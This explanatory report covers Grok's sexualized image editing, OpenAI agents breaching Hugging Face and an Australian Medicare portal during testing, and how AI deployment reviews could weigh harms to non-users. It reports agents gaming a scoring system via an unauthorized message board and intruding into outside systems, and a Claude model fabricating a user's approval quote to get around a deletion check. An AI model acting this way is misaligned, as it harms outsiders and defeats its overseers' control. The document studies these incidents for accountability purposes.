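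X could have produced better measures from its own records: how many different people were shown, how many accounts saw each image, and how long each image stayed up. CCDH could check how long images stayed up only from outside the company. It found that 29 percent of the sexualized images of children in its sample were still accessible on January 15, according to Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*.

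### The case for blaming the user

xAI, since renamed SpaceX Super Intelligence, puts the responsibility on the people who ask for the images. Its terms of service make users responsible for what Grok produces. Musk announced on January 3 that anyone who made illegal content with Grok would face the same consequences as someone who uploaded it. In July the company sued a user for the first time, a man in South Carolina whom it accuses of generating child sexual abuse material, as Stanciuc (2026), in *xAI’s first lawsuit against a user tests who is responsible*, reports. In November it said it had acted promptly when "bad actors" found ways to misuse the tool, and called for their prosecution.

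Holding users responsible makes some sense. The user supplies the intention, most requests to an image editor are innocent, and a credible threat of prosecution discourages abuse with any company's software. In the Delft data, 839 users made the 1,526 confirmed requests, and nine of those users made a fifth of them. Suspending those nine early would have spared many people. But 669 users made only one such request each, and they could be punished only after the image existed.

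The company controlled nearly everything else. It chose the model's instructions, opened the feature to everyone and published the results from its own account. AI Forensics argues that xAI cannot call the abuse unforeseeable, because plain requests were enough to produce it. The decline in January supports this, because it followed changes that only the company could make. Virginia also alleges that most major AI developers had designed their products to prevent such images.

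Holding the developer responsible does not excuse the user. Coase would have asked which of them could avoid the harm at lower cost, and changing one feature costs far less than tracing hundreds or thousands of people afterward. xAI's terms of service do not settle the matter either, because the woman in the photograph, like the injured people in Pigou's standard case, is not a party to them.

Limiting the feature to paying users worked a little like a tax, sharply reducing the number of images. Payment can also make a user easier to identify. Unlike Pigou's tax, the fee was unrelated to the harm and went to the company. Virginia's attorney general, Jay Jones, argues that the change simply made the abuse profitable.

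Musk has accused Grok's critics of looking for an excuse for censorship. Dixon replied that this accusation deflects from "systematic violence against women and girls". The censorship argument would be stronger against a ban on all altered pictures of politicians, because that ban would also prohibit satire. A rule against sexualizing people without their consent still allows most satire.

### What regulators and courts have done

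| Authority | Action in 2026 | Latest known position |
|---|---|---|
| Ofcom, the British media regulator | Opened an investigation on January 12 | Still open on October 14 |
| California's attorney general | Opened an investigation on January 14 | No result announced |
| European Commission | Opened an investigation on January 26 | Undecided on December 3 |
| Attorneys general of Virginia and Oregon | Sued on November 23 | Newly filed |

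Ofcom can fine X up to £18 million or 10 percent of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. According to Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026), in October the regulator set aside the part of the case about protecting children from harmful content so it could concentrate on illegal content. It had not yet issued the provisional notice that must precede a finding against X.

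Ofcom is investigating whether X updated its risk assessment before making significant changes to its service, according to SCL's *Ofcom launches investigation into X over Grok sexualised imagery* (2026). The European Commission is investigating a similar question about Grok's functions, according to its *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026). The Digital Services Act, an EU law, requires very large platforms to assess the risks they create for society. Vergnolle found that X's three annual reports never assessed Grok, and that one rated the spread of child sexual abuse material a "low risk item".

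These laws were written for platforms and fit chatbots poorly. AI Forensics noted in January that the Digital Services Act did not cover Grok's separate app and website, and Ofcom (2026) acknowledged in February that the British act has limits in how it applies to AI chatbots.

Virginia and Oregon are using consumer protection law. Virginia alleges that the companies misled consumers about their safeguards, and it wants $2,500 for each willful violation and the profits from the alleged wrongdoing. That theory concerns what the companies told their customers, so it does not directly address the injury to people who were never customers. Private plaintiffs have also sued, some alleging that xAI left out standard guardrails and others that it trained its model on child sexual abuse material. None of these cases appears to have reached a judgment.

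In the United States, the Take It Down Act of 2025 made it a crime to publish non-consensual intimate images, including AI-generated ones. "Intimate" usually means nude, according to *Undressed Images Spur Regulators*, so many of the pictures CCDH counted may fall outside the law. Shultz, Heumann and colleagues (2026) explain in *Targeted and Ignored* that American and British rules now also require platforms to remove such images within 48 hours, while the EU has no fixed deadline.

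A 48-hour deadline helps a person who has found an image, but it does little against a surge. At the average rate CCDH reported, 190 a minute, Grok would have posted about 550,000 more sexualized images in that time. Shultz and colleagues object that European rules, too, depend on victims to find and report the images. Early evidence on deterrence is also discouraging. Fontana and colleagues cite a study of three forums for making such images, which found that a new American regulation did not reduce activity there.

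The EU has since moved from removal to prevention. On December 2, 2026, its AI Act began to ban systems that generate realistic images of an identifiable person's intimate parts, or of that person in sexually explicit activities, without explicit consent. The maximum fine is €35 million or 7 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher (Jarovsky, 2026, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*). Providers need adequate technical safeguards before they put a system on the EU market (Kitson, 2026, *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect*). This puts the duty on the companies that control the systems, although this ban too may leave out pictures in swimwear. One day after it took effect, nine of the ten most popular websites for undressing people with AI were still accessible in the EU (NewsIreland.EU, 2026, *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online*). That is too soon to judge the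 ban, but enforcing it against small sites abroad will be harder than enforcing it against X.

### A test before release

A simple test would have caught the problem. Testers could have used photographs of adults who had agreed to take part, requested edits the company's rules should forbid, and counted the refusals. If Grok had complied with even half the requests, the chance of ten refusals in a row would have been about one in a thousand.

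Finding the abuse that remained in February and March requires a larger sample. When 3 percent of conversations are abusive, a random sample of 100 will contain no abuse about one time in 20, while a random sample of 300 will contain nine abusive conversations on average. A company can get such a sample by first releasing the feature to a small share of users and having people review the results. Fontana and colleagues add that safeguards should judge a conversation as a whole, since a request that looks harmless by itself may be harmful in context.

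Stricter safeguards have a downside for users. If X had used the Delft team's model as an automatic filter, it would have wrongly blocked about 2 percent of conversations with images. But few consenting people would have been affected, since users presented themselves as the person in the picture in only 57 of the 1,526 confirmed cases, and some of those users may have been lying.

A test of this kind helps a company that does not know what its system will do. Jones alleges that weak safeguards at xAI "were not a failure but a feature". If that is true, the company would have learned nothing new from a failed test, and only a rule blocking release after a failed test would have protected the people in the pictures.

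## Breaches of Hugging Face and Medicare systems by OpenAI agents

Grok's image editing hurt people after X had released it to the public, but in two incidents in mid-2026, AI agents harmed outsiders while OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, was still running them internally. An agent is an AI model that carries out a task over many steps, using tools such as a web browser. In June, an agent researching medical spending broke into an Australian government website. In July, about 700 agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. The known damage was limited in both cases. Hugging Face discovered the intrusion itself within days, while Australia's government heard about its breach from OpenAI 83 days after it happened. Neither Hugging Face nor the government had agreed to take part in a test, and the law compensates outsiders for only some kinds of loss.

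### Hugging Face in July

OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit flaws in software. Some tasks were impossible by mistake, and agents given them began looking for other ways to get a passing score. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents exchanged ideas on an unauthorized message board from July 8. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face, which began on July 11.

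The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* repeated the early explanation that the agents were trying to steal the test's solutions. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, later concluded that they were mainly trying to learn how the scoring worked so they could fool it. Under either explanation, Hugging Face's losses were a by-product of a search for a better score, much like the side-street residents' losses in the two-road town.

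METR based its finding about motive on about 1,300 records of agents' actions and reasoning, all supplied by OpenAI. The investigators relied heavily on AI tools to read the records, and warn that these tools were often unreliable. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the report, though METR says OpenAI cut nothing else important to the conclusions. Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, adds in a summary, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, that the agreed scope excluded the extent of the damage and OpenAI's plans to put things right.

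The best account of the damage comes from the victim, Hugging Face. Its *Security incident disclosure*, published on July 16, 2026, reported unauthorized access to some internal datasets and several credentials. The company found no tampering with its public models and datasets, but was still checking whether the intruders had reached customers' data. Its staff closed the security hole, rebuilt the affected machines, replaced credentials, brought in outside specialists and informed the police. Safeguards on commercial AI models blocked requests to analyze the attack because they could not distinguish a defender from an attacker, so the company ran a model on its own computers instead.

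Hugging Face also advised its users to replace their access tokens, which work like passwords. If 100,000 users each spent six minutes doing so, they lost 10,000 hours in total. Nobody has published a figure for the time users lost or for the company's own repairs.

### The Medicare portal in June

Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the Australian case from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that a minister released on November 23. Early on June 19, an agent failed to get non-public data from one health agency, then broke into a statistics portal run by Services Australia, which is responsible for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. The agent retrieved public and non-public data.

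Mitchell (2026) reports in *Experts urge tighter AI controls after Medicare breach* that OpenAI said the agent had accessed aggregate statistics and file names, with no sign that it had seen patients' personal details. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable", according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026).

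| | Hugging Face | Medicare portal |
|---|---|---|
| Harm | July 11 to about July 13 | June 19 |
| Detection by the victim | Within days | None known before OpenAI's email |
| Detection by OpenAI | After Hugging Face reported the attack | By August 12 |
| Notice | From Hugging Face to OpenAI | From OpenAI to Services Australia, September 10 |
| Public disclosure | Hugging Face on July 16, OpenAI on July 21 | By September 25 |
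| Repairs by the victim | Closed the hole, rebuilt machines, replaced credentials | Confirmed the weakness and strengthened security |
| Response from OpenAI | Stronger safeguards and published reports | Offer of a briefing and evidence |

Accounts differ on how long the July attack lasted. Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026) gives six days, while California's attorney general gives about two and a half days. METR's dates fit the shorter figure, and the longer one probably covers the whole time agents used the message board. OpenAI does not appear to have announced compensation for either victim.

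### Where the time went

News of the Medicare breach took 92 days to reach the prime minister's office. OpenAI took up to 54 days to notice what its agent had done. Its security team found the breach by reviewing records of "billions" of agent runs. The email to Services Australia came 29 days after the latest date on which the team could have recorded the incident. The Australian government then took nine days to pass the news to the prime minister's office.

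The middle delay is the hardest to defend. OpenAI may have needed time to confirm what had happened. Security researchers' common practice of keeping a weakness secret until it is fixed is a reason to delay telling the public, but not the system's owner. While Services Australia was unaware of the breach, others could have used the same weakness, and records that might have shown what the agent took could have expired.

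OpenAI also reported the breach through a poor channel, an inbox for security tips from the public, where the email sat for almost 36 hours until a daily check. The email explained that an OpenAI model had entered the server and read files, but it arrived among ordinary reports of weaknesses. The owner of a system needs to fix a reported weakness, but after a break-in should also investigate what the intruder did. A phone call to the agency's security chief would probably have saved several days.

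Hugging Face did not have to wait for such a notice because its automated tools detected unusual activity. Smaller organizations may have nothing comparable. Even Hugging Face did not know which model was behind the attack when it published its account, five days before OpenAI announced that its agents were responsible.

On November 10, Albanese's government accepted all 18 recommendations of a rapid review without publishing the review's findings. According to Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026), one recommendation was to consider mandatory safety reporting with a deadline. A deadline that starts when a developer discovers an incident would have shortened the 29 days between discovery and reporting, but not the 54 days before discovery. The government also plans new AI laws from 2027 and, according to ABC News' *Australia to launch AI safety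 regulator after OpenAI's breach* (2026), a dedicated AI safety regulator.

### Harm before release

A review held only before release would not have prevented either breach. The main model in the Hugging Face attack was internal, and the agent in Australia lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. A later refusal by OpenAI to release them would have protected future customers but not the people whose systems the agents had already entered. *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*, from the Pennsylvania Attorney General's Office, describes the July model as "released", which shows how easily people assume that a model can do harm only after its launch.

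Testing can be more dangerous for outsiders than release. Testers often remove a model's safeguards to learn what it could do without them. They may also run many copies, as OpenAI did when it launched tens of thousands of agents in the July evaluation. Outsiders then depend on the barriers around the test and on people monitoring it.

Canada's directive on automated decisions exempts laboratory tests, which makes sense if nothing in the laboratory can affect anyone outside. Testing an agent that can get onto the internet is more like running a pilot, which the directive covers, except that the people affected do not know they are part of it.

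Requiring the full release review before every test would be impractical, since the review depends on test results. But before a test, a developer can ask what the model could reach if the barriers failed, and who would notice.

### What negligence law offers a stranger

Someone who carelessly injures a stranger, such as a driver who hits a pedestrian, can owe compensation even though the two have no contract. In common-law countries such as the United States and Australia, the injured person must show that the defendant had a duty to take care, failed to take it, and thereby caused a kind of damage that the law recognizes.

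Foreseeability affects both the duty of care and the extent of liability. Courts generally ask whether a reasonable person would have foreseen this kind of harm, not every step that led to it. OpenAI could argue that nobody expected hundreds of agents to organize themselves, but Hugging Face would need to show only that an agent trained in hacking could foreseeably escape a test and attack someone. Greenblatt notes that, by OpenAI's account, agents had been using unauthorized message boards in training since May. The Medicare breach is a harder case because the agent had an ordinary research task, but any developer will now find it difficult to call such an incident unforeseeable.

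In *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), the American judge Learned Hand reasoned that the duty of care requires a precaution if B < P × L, where B is the precaution's cost, P the probability of the harm it would prevent and L the size of that harm. Suppose better containment costs a developer $2 million a year and prevents a 10 percent annual chance of a break-in. The break-in would cost outsiders $50 million and the developer $5 million. The expected loss is $5.5 million a year, so the developer should pay for containment. But its own share of that loss is only $500,000, so without liability it would save money by taking the risk.

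Liability changes this only if victims discover who harmed them and can prove it. If a quarter of the outsiders' losses led to successful claims, the developer would expect to pay $1.25 million in compensation and bear $500,000 of its own losses. The total of $1.75 million is still less than the cost of containment. Late notice therefore weakens the developer's incentive to prevent the next breach, in addition to delaying repairs.

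Causation should be easier to prove here than in Leonia, where nobody could show which drivers an app had sent. Hugging Face recorded more than 17,000 actions by the intruders, and OpenAI has the agents' records. But Hugging Face could not connect the two sets of records by itself, and Services Australia might never have learned of the breach without the email. A non-user's case can therefore depend on evidence that the defendant holds and the non-user does not know exists.

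American courts often reject negligence claims for purely financial loss by people who have suffered no injury or property damage. In the *Southern California Gas Leak Cases* (2019), California's Supreme Court rejected claims from businesses that had lost customers when a gas leak drove residents away. Hugging Face has a better argument because the agents entered its machines and it had to rebuild some of them. Its users, who may have lost only time replacing tokens, would have a much weaker case.

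An intrusion that leaves a computer working normally is also hard to fit into older property law. In *Intel v. Hamidi* (2003), the same court rejected a claim over unwanted emails because the emails had neither damaged Intel's computers nor impaired their operation. Computer-crime laws cover intrusions more directly, but they usually apply only if someone gained access knowingly or intentionally. OpenAI has said the Medicare breach was unintentional.

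Australia's review recommended options for a "failure to prevent" offence. The country already has one for foreign bribery, under which a company can be guilty if someone acting for it pays a bribe, unless it had adequate procedures to prevent this. If a similar offence covered AI agents, a court would examine the company's precautions and would not need to decide whether software can intend anything.

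### California's suit

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on November 16, 2026, over the Hugging Face attack. The suit appears to be the first by a US state over the attack, according to the BBC, as cited in Bot Mutiny's *California Sues OpenAI Over Hugging Face Attack* (2026). Bonta alleges public nuisance and unfair competition but not negligence, which Florida alleged in a June suit over ChatGPT, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026).

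A negligence claim would require damage to a particular victim, but public nuisance law lets a state act against a danger to the community. In the *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, California Attorney General Bonta argues that people who rely on internet-connected computers should not have to "bear the cost of protecting themselves" from AI companies' unsafe experiments, a cost that economists would call an externality.

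A few developers can contain their tests at far lower cost than millions of organizations can prepare for tests they know nothing about. This is true even if OpenAI's tests add little to the costs of website owners, who need defenses against criminals anyway. Hugging Face, for example, had a security hole that it then closed.

Bonta calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" and says that OpenAI ignored or missed warning signs in the weeks before it. Bonta also says OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. That figure does not show how many of the incidents reached outsiders or did any harm.

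OpenAI replied that the suit appears to single it out for a problem every major AI lab has identified. Its spokesperson said the company has since published detailed technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and created a framework for identifying agents that depart from its instructions (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*).

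This reply has some support. METR has documented dozens of incidents across the major AI companies, according to The Decoder. But a problem that every lab knows about is also foreseeable, and American courts have long refused to treat an industry's usual practice as a complete defense. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), Hand's court held tugboat owners responsible for lacking radios that could have warned them of a storm, even though few tugs carried radios.

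A better argument for OpenAI is that other companies may disclose less if the one that reveals most about its failures is the first to be sued. METR's investigators worried that their report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in. They called OpenAI "very forthcoming", whereas Bonta says it gave the state little more than public material and redacted messages. Both descriptions could be accurate, because OpenAI and METR agreed on the scope of METR's work, while the state wanted details of every incident. A court could reduce a penalty to reward openness without excusing the conduct being penalized.

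Public nuisance is an uncertain basis for the case. In 2017, a California appeals court upheld much of an order requiring three companies to pay for dealing with lead paint in homes, which suggests the state's courts will apply the doctrine to a dangerous product. Oklahoma's Supreme Court took a narrower view in 2021, when it threw out a $465 million opioid judgment against Johnson & Johnson.

Bonta wants the court to make OpenAI change its practices, pay civil penalties and give up profits from the conduct. California's Unfair Competition Law allows up to $2,500 for each violation. If the court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation, the maximum would be $200,000, which is trivial for OpenAI. If it counted a misleading statement to each of a million customers, the maximum would be $2.5 billion. An order to change practices would probably help people who don't use OpenAI's systems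 more than a $200,000 penalty would. Hugging Face would still have to bring its own claim to recover its costs.

### The EU's new Product Liability Directive

The EU's new Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) will soon give Europeans another route to compensation. Member states must write it into national law by December 9, 2026, and it applies to products that companies place on the market or put into service after that date. It expressly treats software, including AI systems, as a product, but exempts free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity.

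Any individual who suffers covered damage from a defective product can claim, whether or not they bought or used it. The claimant does not have to prove that the manufacturer was careless. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. An insurer that has paid an injured person may be able to take over that person's claim.

The directive covers death, physical injury and medically recognized psychological harm. It also covers damage to property, except property used only for professional purposes, and the destruction or corruption of data not used professionally. If a defective agent wiped a stranger's family photographs, the stranger could claim the cost of restoring them. The directive does not cover financial loss or invasion of privacy on their own, so if an agent only read a person's medical records, that person could not claim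 unless they suffered medically recognized psychological harm.

The rules on proof address the problem that Hugging Face and Services Australia faced. Once a claimant has presented enough evidence to make the claim plausible, a court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence. If the manufacturer refuses, the court must presume that the product was defective. It must also presume a defect if the product broke mandatory safety rules meant to prevent that kind of damage, or obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use. If a defect is established and the damage is typical of it, the court presumes that the defect caused the damage.

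A further presumption applies in technically complex cases. A claimant who would face excessive difficulty proving the case despite disclosure need only show that a defect, a causal link or both are likely. The manufacturer can rebut any of these presumptions. None of them helps someone who does not know that an AI system was involved, since that person has nobody to ask for evidence.

A model on sale before December 9 remains under the old rules, but a substantial modification after that date can bring it under the new ones. The manufacturer is also responsible for defects that arise from updates under its control. This could cover an update that makes an agent more persistent and so more likely to damage other people's data.

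The directive would not cover either breach even if it happened next year, because it compensates only individuals, and Hugging Face is a company and Services Australia a public agency. A manufacturer also has a defense if it never placed the product on the market or put it into service, which would probably cover a model being tested in an American laboratory. In 2022 the European Commission proposed a companion directive that would have made it easier for both companies and individuals to prove negligence in AI cases, but it announced in 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal. A European company in Hugging Face's position would therefore have to rely mainly on its own country's liability law.

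## How frontier AI deployment reviews could count non-users

Liability law compensates some people after an AI system has hurt them, but usually only for serious kinds of loss. A developer could catch smaller harms earlier, in the deployment review where it decides whether and how to release a model or an update. The reviews published by Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind concentrate on catastrophes, misuse and the treatment of users. They protect non-users from some dangers, but they do not appear to add up everyday harms, such as the time strangers spend answering an assistant's messages. Most of the methods for counting these harms already exist, some of them in the same reviews, but no developer appears to have combined them.

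### What the companies test

Developers describe their tests in a system card, a report they publish with a new model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are one model with two levels of safeguards, has more than 200 pages. It covers catastrophic risks, hacking, harmful requests, agent safety, alignment (whether the model behaves as intended), the model's welfare, and capabilities.

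Many of these tests protect people who will never use Claude. If a model helps someone make a biological weapon or run a covert influence campaign, most of the victims are strangers. But no section of the card covers everyday harms to outsiders. The capabilities section reports that the new model matches or beats Claude Fable 5 on coding tasks at roughly half the cost per task to the customer. A test that counts only finished tasks and the customer's bill would not lower a model's score for sending strangers twice as many emails.

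The card does show how training can teach a model to finish tasks at other people's expense. Some training tasks showed the model a login screen but gave it no password, and it scored higher if it guessed its way in. In a later test with similar screens, every Claude model Anthropic tested searched for credentials every time. Anthropic removed the affected tasks from future training. In real use, a password usually protects somebody else's account, so this habit could harm people unconnected to the user.

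Anthropic also monitors its own staff's use of its models. In fewer than 0.01 percent of the responses it monitored, the model got around a restriction to finish a task. Once, when a deletion required the user's approval, it supplied a quotation the user had never written. If a company's models produced 100 million responses a day, a rate of 0.01 percent would still mean 10,000 cases a day. To judge the harm, a reviewer would also need to know how many of those cases affected people other than the user, and how badly.

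A newer system card goes a little further. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists a section in the card on whether the model tends to publish harmful content to public package registries, the online libraries from which programmers download code. Those programmers may never have used Claude, so a system card can include a test of what an agent does to outsiders.

OpenAI's safety overview for GPT-6 Astra highlights harmful requests, agents that users ask to help with fraud or violent attacks, and limits for users under 18. A week after publishing the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI added a warning that "the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings". This applies even more to harms that nobody has looked for.

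Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) addresses severe risks from very capable models. In an earlier report on Gemini 3 Pro, the company estimated the harm from chemical, biological and nuclear misuse. It called these estimates "highly uncertain" but made them because a rough figure helps it decide which scenarios to study first. The same reasoning supports a rough estimate of everyday harm, for which data are much easier to collect.

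### What codes and laws add

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in 2025, gives developers a voluntary way to show that they comply with the AI Act. Its safety chapter applies only to the most capable models. Developers that sign it must always assess four risks: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. They must also consider other large-scale risks to health, safety, fundamental rights and society.

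California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, is narrower. It defines a catastrophic risk as the risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. Anthropic lists both the code and the California law among the rules its compliance framework is meant to satisfy.

| | Catastrophic harm to the public | Everyday costs to non-users | Measurement after release | Review of updates | Complaints from outsiders |
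|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Covered | No section on them | Regular risk reports, monitoring of staff's use | A card with each model release | General support page |
| OpenAI | Covered | None among the results it highlights | Tests new models on difficult requests from real use | Compares a new model with an earlier one | Inbox for security tips |
| Google DeepMind | Covered | Outside the framework's stated aim | Checks for dangerous capabilities throughout a model's life | May update a model's card when the model changes | Involves outside parties "where required or appropriate" |
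| EU code | Covered | Only if they amount to a systemic risk | Monitoring and reports of serious incidents | New report when the risks may have changed | Suggests reporting channels and talks with affected groups |
| California's SB 53 | Covered | Not covered | Reports of critical safety incidents within 15 days | New report for a substantially modified model | A way to contact the developer, and a state channel for critical incidents |

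New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 take effect at the start of 2027 and also focus on frontier safety. New York requires developers to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, and Illinois will require annual independent audits from 2028. If a developer produced figures on everyday harm, an auditor could check those too.

The column on updates matters most for non-users. Companies and legislators mainly ask for a new review when a model becomes more capable or changes substantially. Anthropic says it may skip its most laborious studies for models that don't push the frontier, since these are unlikely to change its assessment of catastrophic risk. That is sensible for risks such as biological weapons, but a developer can make an assistant far more of a nuisance to strangers by rewriting a line of its instructions, without training a new model. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1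 Pro Model Card* (2026) allows for updates when Google improves or revises the model, but a change in instructions may never appear in a model card.

### Do assistants consider other people?

Research on AI assistants has paid more attention to whether they are loyal to their users than to how they affect other people. *SovereignPA-Bench* (2026), for example, tests whether 17 open-weight models, acting as personal agents, serve their users when they have to work through a platform with other aims. The most faithful models were also the least intrusive, which benefits users but doesn't show that the models are considerate toward anyone else. A perfectly faithful agent might call every plumber in town to save its user ten dollars.

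The weaknesses highlighted in *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (2026) also concern users, despite its broad title. Models scored relatively low on leaving people to do their own planning and on providing information in a way that preserves their independence.

One reason for this focus is technical. *When Single-User-Oriented LLM-based Assistants Involve Others* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) explains that the standard format for conversations with a language model has a single "user" role for all human input. Training then commonly reduces people's feedback to one score. If those scores come from users, they include no feedback from a receptionist who has to answer the assistant's call. Similarly, a navigation app's objective leaves out the people who live along a shortcut.

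Chen and colleagues reviewed 58 studies published since 2023 in which an assistant designed for one person came to involve others. They define a non-user as someone who does not operate the assistant but becomes involved through information about them, nearby sensors, or what the assistant produces or does. They found 118 risks. Researchers had built or tested a response to 32 of these (27 percent), had only proposed one for another 70, and had recorded none for the remaining 16.

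Several of the risks fall on people who never chose to use the assistant. An agent with access to someone's email and calendar can piece together sensitive facts about that person's friends. A microphone can pick up bystanders. In one case, someone impersonated the user and got an assistant to broadcast false claims about a third person. Another study in the review warns that assistants that message a user's colleagues for information can take up too much of the colleagues' time. Chen et al. list that burden among the problems that still need evaluation.

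These counts reflect what researchers chose to study, not how often assistants cause harm. Chen and colleagues included only studies that described a risk, and they did not weigh the risks against the benefits. Their review is still good evidence of a gap in testing, because the responses are missing even from papers that had already identified the problem.

Some tests already score an agent on more than task success. *Trust and Task Completion in the World of Consumer AI Agents* (2026) describes two of them. ST-WebAgentBench counts a task as done only if the agent broke no policy, and EnterpriseOps-Gym also checks for side effects. The paper also notes that an agent that does nothing gets a perfect safety score and is almost useless. A test of consideration for others therefore has to report helpfulness as well.

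A direct test would give an assistant the same task twice and change only the burden on somebody else. The assistant's next call would go to an automated booking line in one version and to a clinic with one receptionist and a full waiting room in the other. An assistant that gives weight to other people's time should call the clinic less readily. Harder versions could draw on *TrustMI* (2026), which examines how assistants decide whether to trust their users. It separates requests whose consequences fall on the user, such as resigning without notice, from requests whose consequences fall on a specific other person, such as a complaint to a landlord about a neighbor. In the second kind, the assistant has heard only the user's side.

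### Five contacts instead of two

Suppose an assistant books repairs and appointments by contacting local businesses, and handles 100,000 tasks a day. It contacts two businesses per task and succeeds 80 percent of the time. After an optimization update, it contacts five per task and succeeds 84 percent of the time. All the numbers are invented.

The update produces 4,000 more successes a day. If each saves its user 30 minutes, users gain 2,000 hours. It also produces 300,000 more contacts. If each takes an employee two minutes, the businesses lose 10,000 hours. The net loss is 8,000 hours a day, but reviewers who looked only at task success would approve the update.

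The calculation is simple enough to do before any test. If an update adds c contacts per task, raises the success rate by s and saves the user v minutes per success, it breaks even when each contact costs outsiders

s × v / c

minutes. Here that is 0.04 × 30 / 3 = 0.4 minutes, or 24 seconds. The developer therefore doesn't need to know exactly how long a contact takes. It needs to know whether the answer is above or below 24 seconds, and anyone who has answered a business phone could make a good guess.

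The developer also has more than two choices. Suppose the success rate rises with each extra contact as follows:

| Contacts per task | Success rate | Break-even time for the latest contact |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 80% | |
| 3 | 82.5% | 45 seconds |
| 4 | 83.5% | 18 seconds |
| 5 | 84% | 9 seconds |

If a contact took staff 30 seconds, three per task would be best, with a net gain of about 420 hours a day, while five would produce a net loss of 500 hours. If a contact took two minutes, even the third would take more time than it saved, because it would have to raise the success rate by almost 7 percentage points to be worthwhile.

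A reviewer who judged the whole product instead of the update would miss that the update does more harm than good. If nobody would make these contacts or save this time without the assistant, the old version saves users 40,000 hours a day and takes about 6,700 from businesses, a net gain of 33,300. The new version saves users 42,000 hours and takes about 16,700 from businesses, a net gain of 25,300. Both versions do more good than harm, but the update reduces the net gain by 8,000 hours a day.

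None of the American laws would require a developer to look for this harm. If an hour of staff time costs $30, the extra contacts cost businesses about $110 million a year. But that loss is staff time spread over more than a hundred million contacts, while California's definition requires a single incident that causes deaths, serious injuries or damage to property.

### A procedure for the update

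The developer would first list who is affected. Staff answer the contacts, owners pay for the staff's time, and human customers wait longer. Rival firms may lose bookings, but this is mostly a transfer, so the developer should record it separately. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives a similar list for an agent that orders supplies. The order affects the vendor, the vendor's rivals, the manufacturer and possibly the safety of workers, none of whom agreed to let the agent act. An impact assessment could include the list if it covers more than the developer's own customers. OpenAI's agents harmed outsiders during internal work in 2026, so a developer should draft the list before it tests an agent on real businesses.

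The review also needs outcomes recorded outside the product. The assistant's logs contain the number of contacts and the length of calls, and the developer should report both because it already has the data. The logs don't include the time a mechanic spends reading a message, walking to the phone and finding their place in the job again. To measure that, the developer could pay a random sample of businesses to record the time. If the time per contact has a standard deviation of three minutes, the average from 400 randomly chosen contacts would usually be within about 18 seconds of the true average, which is precise enough to distinguish an average of two minutes from one of 24 seconds.

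As with navigation apps, a test on a random half of users would mislead the developer, because the same receptionist answers calls from both versions. The developer could instead turn the update on for whole cities or in alternating periods, as Google did with its routes. Alternating days would work poorly here, because staff who learn to ignore unknown callers on Monday will still ignore them on Tuesday. Leaving the update on for several weeks in some cities and off in similar ones would avoid much of this problem. National call centers serve every city at once, so the developer would have to analyze them separately.

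The results should give each group's gains and losses beside the total, and show how the losses vary within a group, because an average can hide large losses for a few members. If the extra contacts were spread evenly across 50,000 businesses, each would get six more a day and lose 12 minutes. But assistants may favor businesses with high ratings. If the top 1,000 received a third of the contacts, each would get 100 more a day and lose more than three hours, while the others would each lose about eight minutes.

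The developer should write its stopping rule before it sees any results. It might promise to return to two contacts if, after four weeks, the estimated time lost per contact is above 24 seconds, or sooner if any type of business loses more than 30 minutes a day. It also has to decide in advance what it will do if the result is unclear. Otherwise, a company under pressure to launch will probably read an unclear result as a good one. If the developer checks the figures every day and stops the test whenever they look favorable, chance alone will sometimes get a harmful update approved. Clinical trial researchers avoid this by fixing the dates of their checks in advance or using stricter limits for early checks.

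AI companies already set some thresholds in advance. In two tests related to biological weapons, Anthropic treats any score above 0.80 as notable, and Mythos 5.1 scored 0.81 and 0.87. These scores inform a broader judgment but do not stop a release by themselves. Mowshowitz complains that such judgments are "a function of vibes" and asks what number would have triggered the next threshold for biological risk. The same complaint would apply to a review of everyday harm that published its figures but no rule for acting on them.

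The next step is a complaint channel, which must work for people without an account. Each time the assistant contacts someone, it could end by giving its name, its developer, a reference number and a way to refuse further contact. *AI Agents and the Law* (2025) gives a legal reason for some of this disclosure. Computer scientists usually model only an agent and its user, but the law of agency also covers the third party, who needs to know that the agent is acting for somebody else before deciding whether to do business. The reference number helps with attribution. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* points out that a vendor's page, the model, its permissions and a weak review can together produce a harmful order, so no liability rule can work without a record of how the agent came to act.

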